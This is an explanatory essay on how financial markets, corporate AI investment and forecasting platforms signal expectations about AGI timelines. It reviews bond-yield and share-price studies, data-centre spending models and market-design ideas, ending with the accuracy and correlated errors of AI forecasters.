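Andrews and Farboodi looked directly for the effect of AI news. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

Long-term yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks afterward. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. This may be because outside testers had early access to some models, but the longer window also leaves more time for unrelated news to affect the result.

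Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the periods overlap. The study therefore used a regression in which one day's change in yields can count toward several releases.

Many other events moved bond yields in those years, including bank failures and central bank decisions. To check whether the pattern could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi used a permutation test. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days, keeping the same number in each calendar year, and recalculated the change in yields. They did this 5,000 times. Random dates produced a change in the 10-year yield as extreme as the real one less than 0.5% of the time over 15 trading days on either side, and 4% of the time over 30 days on either side.

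The permutation test assumes that laboratories' release dates are effectively random within a year, which may be wrong if one laboratory speeds up a release in response to another's. A second test keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield history forward or backward by up to 199 trading days. This allows releases to cluster, but it requires yields to behave the same way throughout the period, and it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

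Both tests cover many bonds, and some would look significant by chance, so the table gives p-values corrected for the number of bonds tested. It also splits the releases by whether the Metaculus median date for AGI moved earlier or later around each release.

| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
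| 17 where the AGI date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where it moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly good for the shorter period and weak for the longer one. The result also depends heavily on a few dates. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, when yields were moving sharply anyway. The result holds if any one date is removed, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

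Yields fell mostly around releases that made Metaculus forecasters expect AGI sooner. This is evidence that bond investors and forecasters were reacting to something in common, but it is not independent confirmation from two sources that AI was speeding up. The study used Metaculus to sort the releases and measured both changes over the same weeks, so both could be responses to the same headlines, and forecasters also read financial news.

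Bond yields also moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predicted. Their formula implies that investors who expect AGI sooner should demand higher yields. Someone relying only on the formula and bond yields would have concluded that each impressive release had delayed AGI. Reconciling the two sources requires another theory, and economists proposed several of the candidate theories after seeing the result.

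*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) complicated the finding by adding open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The study covers 47 models released from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open. In the 15 trading days after a closed model came out, 30-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower than before the release period. After an open model, they were 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points higher. With all 47 models combined, the effect was roughly zero. If yields measured only how close investors think transformative AI is, open and closed models of similar ability should not move them in opposite directions.

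Björkegren also checked whether other factors, such as the models' scores, their distance from the leading model or the nationality of the laboratories, explained the split, and found that none did. The direction in which the Metaculus date moved did not explain it either, which is a reason for caution about the pattern in Andrews and Farboodi's data. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, two laboratories with open flagship models, the pattern remained but was less statistically significant.

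### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simplest reading is that investors became more pessimistic about growth. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplified model, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over 30 releases. Growth in rich countries is usually around 2% a year, so investors would have had to stop expecting most of it while AI companies were growing at record speed.

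Investors could instead have lowered the odds of extreme outcomes, meaning extinction or unlimited plenty. In that case, the average release would have cut the yearly chance of such an outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over all 30 releases. Since a probability can't fall below zero, investors would have had to put the yearly chance at about 3% or more before ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with the low yields that Chow and colleagues cited at the time.

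Andrews and Farboodi also found direct evidence that lower odds of extreme outcomes can't fully explain how bond prices moved around releases. Extinction would make every bond worthless, so a change in its probability should affect ordinary and inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity equally. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked ones, possibly because investors expected lower inflation.

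A third possibility is that the gains from AI will be unequal. In Maresca's 2026 model, the gains go mostly to shareholders, while people who hold safe bonds may expect to earn less from their work and so save more. Andrews and Farboodi cite a related model by Ricardo Caballero in which AI makes wealthy households richer. These households save a larger share of their income, which raises demand for safe assets and pushes yields down. In either model, yields can fall while investors become more optimistic about AI.

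Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue grows with the economy but most spending doesn't. They cite the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make existing US debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points.

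In the data they used, from an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points over fifteen days. On their estimate, this would mean that investors had raised their forecast of annual growth by little more than 0.01 points per release, whereas in another model the same fall implies lower growth.

The argument fails if Congress spends the extra revenue or cuts taxes, as it did in the early 2000s. Andrews and Farboodi also found little support for the argument in other prices. If US debt had become safer, the cost of insuring it against default should have fallen, but around releases that cost mostly moved as it would around random dates. Corporate bonds should also have looked riskier by comparison, but the gap between their yields and the government's did not widen around releases that brought the AGI date forward.

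The main difficulty is interpretation, because no existing test shows which of these theories is right, and more than one may be partly right. The release studies are therefore better evidence that investors pay attention to AI than of when they expect it to arrive. Herding is a smaller concern here than in a thin prediction market, since a few copied trades can't move Treasury yields for six weeks.

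### Share prices

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on who will make money from AI as well as on how capable AI becomes. If several laboratories reach AGI at about the same time and compete on price, most of the benefit could go to their customers. Shares could then do badly even though the technology had succeeded.

Higher growth and higher interest rates also push share prices in opposite directions. Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $4 a share next year, they expect the payment to grow by 4% a year, and they require a return of 8%. The share is worth 4 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $100. If AI raises expected growth to 5%, the price rises to $133. But if it also raises the required return to 9%, the price stays at $100. An observer who saw no change in the price might wrongly conclude that investors had ignored the news.

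Companies' relative share prices could be a better test of whether investors expect AGI than the level of the whole market. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* suggests that if investors expected AGI, shares in firms that AI could replace would fall and shares in firms that supply or complement AI would rise. However, a narrower technology that automates office work could produce the same pattern.

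Andrews and Farboodi checked the S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, whose chips several of the labs use. Neither moved clearly around the 30 model releases. Investors may already have expected each model, or the good and bad news for profits may have canceled out.

Nvidia's share price can be a poor measure of AI progress because it can fall on news that suggests AI will advance faster. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model. A week later Nvidia lost a record $589 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether AI companies needed to spend so much on chips. But a cheap, capable model is, if anything, a sign of faster progress. Metaculus forecasters seem to have thought so, since their median date for AGI moved closer that winter, although OpenAI's o3 model probably contributed.

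The week's delay also suggests that something other than the release caused the fall. R1 was public all week, and DeepSeek had released V3, an earlier model in the series, in December. Investors may have needed time to understand what the model meant for chip sales. They may also have sold because others were selling, or because the story had reached the front pages. Share prices alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, just as the one-sided trading on Polymarket wasn't.

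Copying is harder to correct in shares than in contracts, because a share has no settlement date. Its owner can usually profit quickly only by selling it, so Keynes's beauty contest should be strongest in shares. Someone who is sure that AI shares are overpriced could bet against them and be ruined before the price falls.

This difficulty is central to the dispute over whether AI shares are in a bubble. *Progress and peril* (2026), the annual report of the Bank for International Settlements, says that optimism about AI helped the world economy withstand several shocks and kept financing easy, but it lists the sustainability of AI investment among the main dangers. In August 2026 shares were at record highs on strong profits, although real yields had risen. Those profits are evidence against a pure bubble, but some of them come from other companies' spending on AI equipment, which would fall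 if the optimism faded.

Caballero's model helps explain why the dispute is hard to resolve. High share prices make wealthy households richer, their extra saving lowers interest rates, and low rates justify the high share prices and more investment in AI. The boom can sustain itself this way for a while, and its collapse would not prove that investors had been foolish about the technology. Andrews and Farboodi also mention a paper by Andrew Chen in which investors buy AI shares partly as insurance, because the shares would pay off if AI left them worse off, so high prices would reflect fear as well as optimism.

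Share prices also respond to news that has little to do with capabilities. Investors sold AI shares in early November 2026 because they feared tighter permits and regulation for data centers. Stricter rules could delay AI milestones, so the fall may contain some information about timelines. But it also reflects lower expected profits at particular companies, and separating the two effects requires a model of each firm.

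### What spending on data centers implies

Companies' spending is harder to explain as a bet on resale, because a data center is expensive to build and difficult to sell. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer what the companies must believe from this spending. They compare the worldwide capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with the size of the US economy.

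| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155bn | $226bn | $381bn | $755bn | $1,090bn |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

A profit-maximizing company keeps building data centers until the last one only just covers its cost. In the model, the amount of equipment a company wants rises in proportion to the equipment's productivity. Wachter and Wachter therefore calculated that AI equipment and its users would have to become about 2.7 times as productive to make the planned spending worthwhile. This alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, much more than estimates based on which work tasks AI can do, such as Daron Acemoglu's figure of about 0.7 points of productivity over ten years.

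Wachter and Wachter then assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years before 2030. This implies a 25% chance of no further jumps, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. Cumulative extra growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points across these cases. They chose the 50% figure, rather than estimating it, to represent maximum uncertainty and to cover the range of industry forecasts. After 2030, they put the yearly chance of a further jump at about 4%. They derived this figure from share prices, so it is too high if those prices are too high.

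In the model, expected long-run growth rises to about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point. The five extra points of growth would by themselves raise the safe rate by about five points, but investors' uncertainty about whether the booms will happen offsets nearly all of that increase. The extra return that investors require on shares, over the safe rate, rises by about three points. If the model is right, today's real yields are compatible with a widespread belief in a large AI boom, and the low yields of 2023 were weaker evidence against one than they seemed.

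Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* identifies the central assumption that AI companies' expectations about their investments are accurate. There is some reason to trust these expectations, because the companies see their customers' orders and usage before anyone else and, as Wachter and Wachter argue, risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match their investments. A $755 billion commitment is much stronger evidence of belief than a forecast with no money behind it.

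The five companies' spending decisions are not independent, though. Each can see what the others are spending, and an executive who fears falling behind may build because rivals are building. Some of the spending also depends on the same customers' plans. Wachter and Wachter's estimate for Amazon in 2027 relies partly on large commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. If those two laboratories have overestimated demand, Amazon's investment reflects the same mistake and is not separate evidence that they are right. The same would be true of any other supplier that builds for them.

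The spending is also a better guide to demand for computing in the next few years than to the date of AGI. Tools that help programmers and office workers could make AI equipment 2.7 times as productive without being able to do most work as well as people. A company that expected AGI in 2029 and one that expected only a profitable but limited product might order the same number of chips for 2027.

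## Designs that would make AI questions more informative

Exchanges and forecasting sites can change their rules to make AI questions more informative, whereas nobody can redesign the bond market for that purpose. Several changes could reduce the problems caused by money tied up for years, thin trading, copying and badly written settlement rules. The evidence for most of these changes is limited, and almost none of it comes from AI questions.

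### Interest on positions

Paying interest on open positions addresses the long-horizon problem. Kalshi started doing this in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Early in 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%, according to Maresca.

Paying interest on traders' positions could make the price of a distant event much easier to interpret. If traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere and received no interest, Kalshi's 44-cent price for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 would be consistent with beliefs from 35% to 51%. With 3.25% interest and a steady price, that range shrinks to between 42% and 45%. Interest helps less if traders would otherwise buy stocks. If they expect stocks to return 10% a year, the range is still 29% to 56% with interest, even ignoring the risk of owning stocks.

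Maresca tested the policy in simulated markets. In each market, ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2 started with $10,000 apiece and traded a contract on an event with a true probability of either 5% or 95%. Every trader privately saw the results of 200 random draws at that probability, so they all started with a good estimate. After ten rounds of trading, they put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one. The contract settled after either four days or two years, and there were 100 markets of each type.

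| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price (percentage points) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Share of traders' wealth in the contract | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between bid and ask | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |

Paying interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait, but that loss was less than one percentage point. The rise in participation matters more, because a market with more money in it is harder to manipulate. The gap between bid and ask hardly narrowed, so trading was still expensive.

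Simulated traders are weak evidence about real ones. All ten ran on the same model, and Maresca set their appetite for risk through written instructions. Maresca also left out cautious traders after they rarely entered the market in pilot runs. Real exchanges have cautious customers, so the 62% is probably too high. Nobody in the simulation waited two years or needed the money for something else in the meantime. Real two-year contracts that opened under Kalshi's policy could not settle before October 2026, so there is little data from them yet.

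The exchanges pay interest on a position's current value. In Maresca's example, a trader who buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, not on the original $500. This penalizes some of the traders the exchanges most need, because someone who bets against a crowd earns less interest for as long as the crowd keeps pushing the price the wrong way.

### A subsidized market maker

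Interest doesn't help much if nobody has researched the question. A sponsor can pay for research by funding an automated market maker like the one in Ostrovsky's model. The standard choice is the logarithmic version of Hanson's market scoring rule, which rewards traders by the log score. It sets the price of each outcome from the number of shares it has sold:

price of outcome i = exp(qᵢ / b) / [exp(q₁ / b) + … + exp(qₙ / b)]

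Here qᵢ is the number of shares of outcome i that traders hold, n is the number of outcomes, and b is a sum of money the sponsor chooses. Before anyone trades, a share of any outcome costs 1/n. The larger b is, the less each purchase moves the price.

The sponsor can lose at most b × ln n, or about $6,900 with b = $10,000 and two outcomes. Traders pay a total of b × ln[exp(q₁ / b) + … + exp(qₙ / b)] − b × ln n, and the sponsor pays out $1 for each winning share. The first term is always larger than the number of winning shares, so the payout can't exceed what traders paid by more than b × ln n.

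Suppose such a market opens at 50 cents and a trader discovers that the true chance is 60%. Moving the price to 60 cents means buying 4,055 Yes shares for $2,231. The trader gains $1,823 if the event happens and loses the $2,231 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of about $200. That would pay for an afternoon of reading benchmark results, but not for original research. With b = $1 million, the expected profit would be about $20,000, and the sponsor could lose up to $693,000.

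A subsidy also makes the price harder to move with a small trade. A $31 purchase took Polymarket's olympiad contract from 70 to 81 cents. Under the logarithmic rule with b = $10,000, the same move would have cost about $4,570. But a well-informed person with $100 could only move the price from 50 to 50.5 cents, so if a sponsor sets b too high, small traders' knowledge barely affects the price.

On distant questions, a subsidy works poorly unless traders also earn interest on the money they have in the market. If the market above settled in 3.7 years and money earned 4% a year elsewhere, the trader who believed in a 60% chance would stop buying at about 52 cents, because above that price the expected return would be below 4% a year. A sponsor would need to fund both the market maker and the interest. No published study seems to have tested whether subsidies improve forecasts on AI questions.

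### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Forecasting polls can reduce copying by asking people for an answer before showing them anyone else's. Metaculus does this by hiding the community forecast on new questions at first. The site often scores forecasters on the number they have entered when the community forecast is revealed, which gives them a reason to think for themselves before then (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*).

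Laboratory experiments on social influence have produced conflicting results on whether seeing other people's estimates improves a group's average, so hiding them may not help. Metaculus could test this on its own users by showing the community forecast to a random half of them, but it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

Hiding the forecast only at the start does little for Metaculus's AGI questions. The one on weakly general AI opened in January 2020, and everyone who has joined since the forecast was revealed has been able to see the median before entering a date. A better design would hide the forecast again for two weeks each year and ask for new answers. Metaculus could then publish the blind median and range beside the usual ones. If the blind range were 2028 to 2040 and the usual range 2028 to 2036, copying would be a likely reason for the difference.

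Forecasters who know little would lose a useful guide during those two weeks, so they would probably score worse. Some would look up the old median or check Manifold's play-money copy of the question. Exchanges can't use this design, because people need to see a price to trade.

### Nearer questions and fuller ladders

A question that settles next year gives forecasters a score and traders a payout, but it helps forecast AGI only if its answer would change the odds of AGI. Market prices for AGI conditional on each possible answer show how large that change would be.

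Suppose traders put the chance that AI agents will complete month-long software projects without help by the end of 2027 at 40%. They put the chance that OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 at 65% if the agents succeed and 30% if they don't. The overall chance of an announcement is then 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 30%, or 44%, which matches Kalshi's price in April. When the software question settles, that price should rise to 65% or fall to 30%. On Augenblick and Rabin's measure, this would remove about 12% of the uncertainty about the announcement two years before the deadline. If the conditional chances were 46% and 43%, it would remove only about 0.1%. Many popular contracts, such as those on which company will lead a leaderboard this month, are probably similarly uninformative about the announcement.

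An exchange can set up a conditional contract by refunding all trades if the condition fails, or it can list a contract that pays only if both events happen. If the joint contract costs 26 cents and the contract on the condition costs 40, the implied conditional chance is 26/40, or 65%. Each extra contract spreads the same traders across more markets, though, and the link between the two events can't be tested until 2030. A good record on the software question would show that traders understood software agents, but not that they were right about the 65% and the 30%.

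Conditional prices can also mislead people deciding what to do. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) point out in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* that traders might expect more deaths if a government adopts an effective health measure, because governments adopt such measures when many people are dying. Similarly, traders might expect AGI sooner if Congress passes a strict licensing law, because Congress is more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly. A reader who took the price as a measure of the law's effect would conclude that regulation speeds up AI.

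Deadline ladders also divide trading. Kalshi's ladder on OpenAI has only three deadlines, and it doesn't show how the 56% chance of no announcement by the end of 2029 is split among later years. Adding a separate subsidized contract for each later deadline would be expensive. Ten yes/no markets with b = $10,000 could cost a sponsor up to $69,000. One market with ten possible answers, such as each year from 2027 to 2035 and "later", would cost at most $23,000. Its prices would always add up to $1, so the probabilities for different deadlines would be consistent with each other.

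Fan and colleagues describe how to read an existing ladder. They fit a curve through the prices that never falls as the deadline gets later, and assume that between one deadline and the next, the event has the same chance of happening each day if it hasn't happened yet. Their corrections to the prices are small. In Polymarket's real-money geopolitical ladders, a later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one only 0.6% of the time. They recommend that platforms calculate and display near-term odds based on the whole ladder, which would cost almost nothing.

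### Markets that settle without the event

Some AI questions may never have an agreed answer. Experts could still be arguing in 2040 about whether a system from 2032 was AGI. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that works without a known outcome.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own probability. After each entry the market closes with a small, fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last forecast then takes the place of the truth. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone before them earns a score for improving on the person just ahead:

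score = r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)]

Here p is the previous forecast, q is the new one and r is the last one. Suppose the previous forecast was 40% and a forecaster enters 55%. If the last forecast is 60%, the score is +0.076, and if it is 30%, the score is −0.106. Someone who repeats the 40% scores zero. The sponsor multiplies these scores by a sum of money it chooses.

As in Keynes's beauty contest, people earn money by predicting another person's opinion. But that person, the last forecaster, has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some evidence of their own, so a rational forecaster's best guess at their opinion is the forecaster's own honest estimate. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else is honest, honesty pays best. The proof requires enough people to forecast later, because a forecaster near the end could gain by exaggerating to sway the last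 one. If each person has a separate tip that is right 70% of the time, like Ann, Bob and Carol, their formula implies that six later forecasters are enough. To score 50 people on average, the sponsor would close the market with a 1 in 56 chance after each entry.

The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria, such as one where everyone repeats the same number and nobody gains by being the only one to change it. The forecasters would then all earn zero, less than if they were all honest, so the paper considers this outcome less plausible.

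The assumptions are harder to accept for AGI. Forecasters must start from the same probabilities, and each must have evidence that is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. But people who forecast AGI start from very different views of technology and read many of the same reports. If a mistaken report moved them all from 30% to 60%, the market would end near 60% and pay the people who moved it there, whereas in an ordinary market they would eventually lose money.

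*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that a conventional market settled on its own final price would be "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific results would replicate, which predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly. The replications took longer than planned, so the researchers settled the contracts at the final market prices. The market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the replication results to decide their winnings.

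Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment of their own and describe the results for related mechanisms as mixed. Their design also works for questions with clear answers, so it is straightforward to test. A platform could run it alongside ordinary markets on AI questions that settle within months, then compare both sets of prices with the outcomes. Without such a test, a self-resolving market's price for AGI would amount to a poll that rewards its participants in an unusual way.

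### Better settlement rules

Ordinary contracts need rules that match what readers think the question means, which Polymarket's 2025 olympiad contract lacked.

Market rules that name several sources and settle on what most of them report would prevent some of these failures. If three sources each misreport one result in ten, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time. The gain is likely to be smaller for AI questions because many outlets repeat the same press release, so the rules should include at least one source that tests the AI system directly.

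For questions that need judgment, an exchange could name a panel in advance. Traders would be forecasting the panel's opinion, so they would need to know its standards. The panel could publish rulings on past systems before trading opens, for instance on whether DeepMind's Gato or OpenAI's o3 would have counted. A contract that settles in 2035 also needs a rule for replacing members who leave. Panels cost money, and their members would need to avoid trading in the market. Polymarket's current system is cheaper. Fan and colleagues explain that one person proposes an outcome, anyone can dispute it, and holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the dispute. Those voters might themselves have bet on the answer.

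Questions also need a rule for partial success. Metaculus's question on weakly general AI stays open if a system passes three of the four tests and nobody tries the video game. A contract that paid 25 cents for each test passed would account for partial success, but a price of 75 cents could mean three certain passes or a 75% chance of passing all four. A separate question for each test would be clearer. If forecasters put the tests at 95%, 95%, 90% and 30%, readers would see that the last test is the main obstacle and that the chance of passing all four is at most 30%.

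Questions about concrete events are the easiest to settle. When Fan and colleagues decided the outcome of each geopolitical contract from the first public report of the event, they matched Polymarket's settlement 98% of the time. That figure excludes difficult cases, because they had an AI agent search at least twice for the first report of each of 256 events and kept only the 208 whose times they could establish. Even carefully written questions can be hard to settle. In spring 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament for AI forecasters, though all of them were due to settle within a few months.

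Platforms could also publish their record on AI questions separately. Fan and colleagues suggest reporting recall, the share of events that happened that had been priced at 50% or more beforehand. On AI contracts, this would show how often the market failed to anticipate milestones that were reached.

### AI forecasters as traders

Small contracts on AI milestones are often mispriced because nobody finds them worth an hour's work. AI forecasters could do that work for a few cents, which should make prices more informative under Grossman and Stiglitz's model. AI forecasters could also have spotted that Manifold's two markets on the Millennium problems had inconsistent prices.

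AI forecasters are now good enough for this to matter. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of its ten best bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

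| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. At −0.26, the two probabilities are almost identical. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

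Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. The test uses superforecasters' answers from 2024 and a statistical adjustment for newer questions, which becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that an AI's forecasts will move whenever the market does if they are anchored to market prices. If such systems traded on those markets, they could reinforce a price move that no news had caused. The Metaculus tournaments are better evidence of independent ability, since the bots couldn't copy the professionals' forecasts.

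Some bots already trade for real money. Astral Codex Ten describes a founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose bots lost money are less likely to talk about it, so such stories don't show how the average bot performs.

A market could have thousands of AI traders and still contain few independent opinions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested this with copies of small language models that traded through Hanson's logarithmic rule. The questions were quiz items with one true and one false answer. The errors of copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent forecasters:

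| Correlation of errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (copies of one model) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.40 (models from different families) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.20 (typical of people) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The markets matched the formula. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether there were five traders or forty, and a single copy got 70%. Much of the similarity came from preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer. In one family of larger models, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so developers are unlikely to skip it to get more varied answers.

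Quiz questions are a poor substitute for forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used 568 resolved questions from the Metaculus poll and found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among people and concludes that the three models act almost as one. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because forecasters can have identical errors without copying each other or making a mistake. For example, two perfect forecasters who both say 50% on a coin toss will always have the same error. A fair test would measure people and models on the same questions.

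Spiro's three models did share one clear bias, overestimating the probability of Yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found a shared optimistic error in trading signals from several language models. Kalshi's traders already buy too much Yes on contracts about what a company will do, so AI traders with this bias would add to the distortion. But Spiro tested older models without web search, and better ones may have less of the bias.

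Models' errors overlap much less with the market's than with one another's. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models with market prices and found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's. Seven of the ten beat the market when its price was near 50%, but they did worst when the price was close to 0 or 100%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined its system's forecasts with prices from heavily traded markets. The best mixture gave the AI about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either source alone, although the AI alone was less accurate than the market. The first few capable AI traders may therefore add a good deal of information to a price set by people, but the hundredth copy of the same model would add almost nothing.

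The choice and weighting of bots also matter. In the summer tournament, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026) tested 15 models on questions from Manifold's play-money markets. Combining their forecasts with a simple formula, which set each model's weight using past questions, was more accurate than any single model or the plain average. The combined models, which had no web access, were still less accurate than Manifold's prices. The large models' lead over small ones also shrank from 36% to 9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. Tests on older questions can therefore give a model credit for an answer it saw in training.

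Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms monitor how many independent forecasters their AI traders are equivalent to, and consider requiring each trader to disclose which model it uses. Metaculus could also publish separate poll medians for people and bots. Spiro looked for signs that chatbots had influenced the Metaculus community on 179 questions open when ChatGPT appeared, and found no clear effect. But the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated.

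These results all concern questions that settled within a few years, and the tournament questions settled within months. They are a good reason to use AI forecasters on next year's benchmarks and product launches. But bots get no more feedback than people do on forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and they may agree on a date only because their models were trained on much of the same writing about AI.
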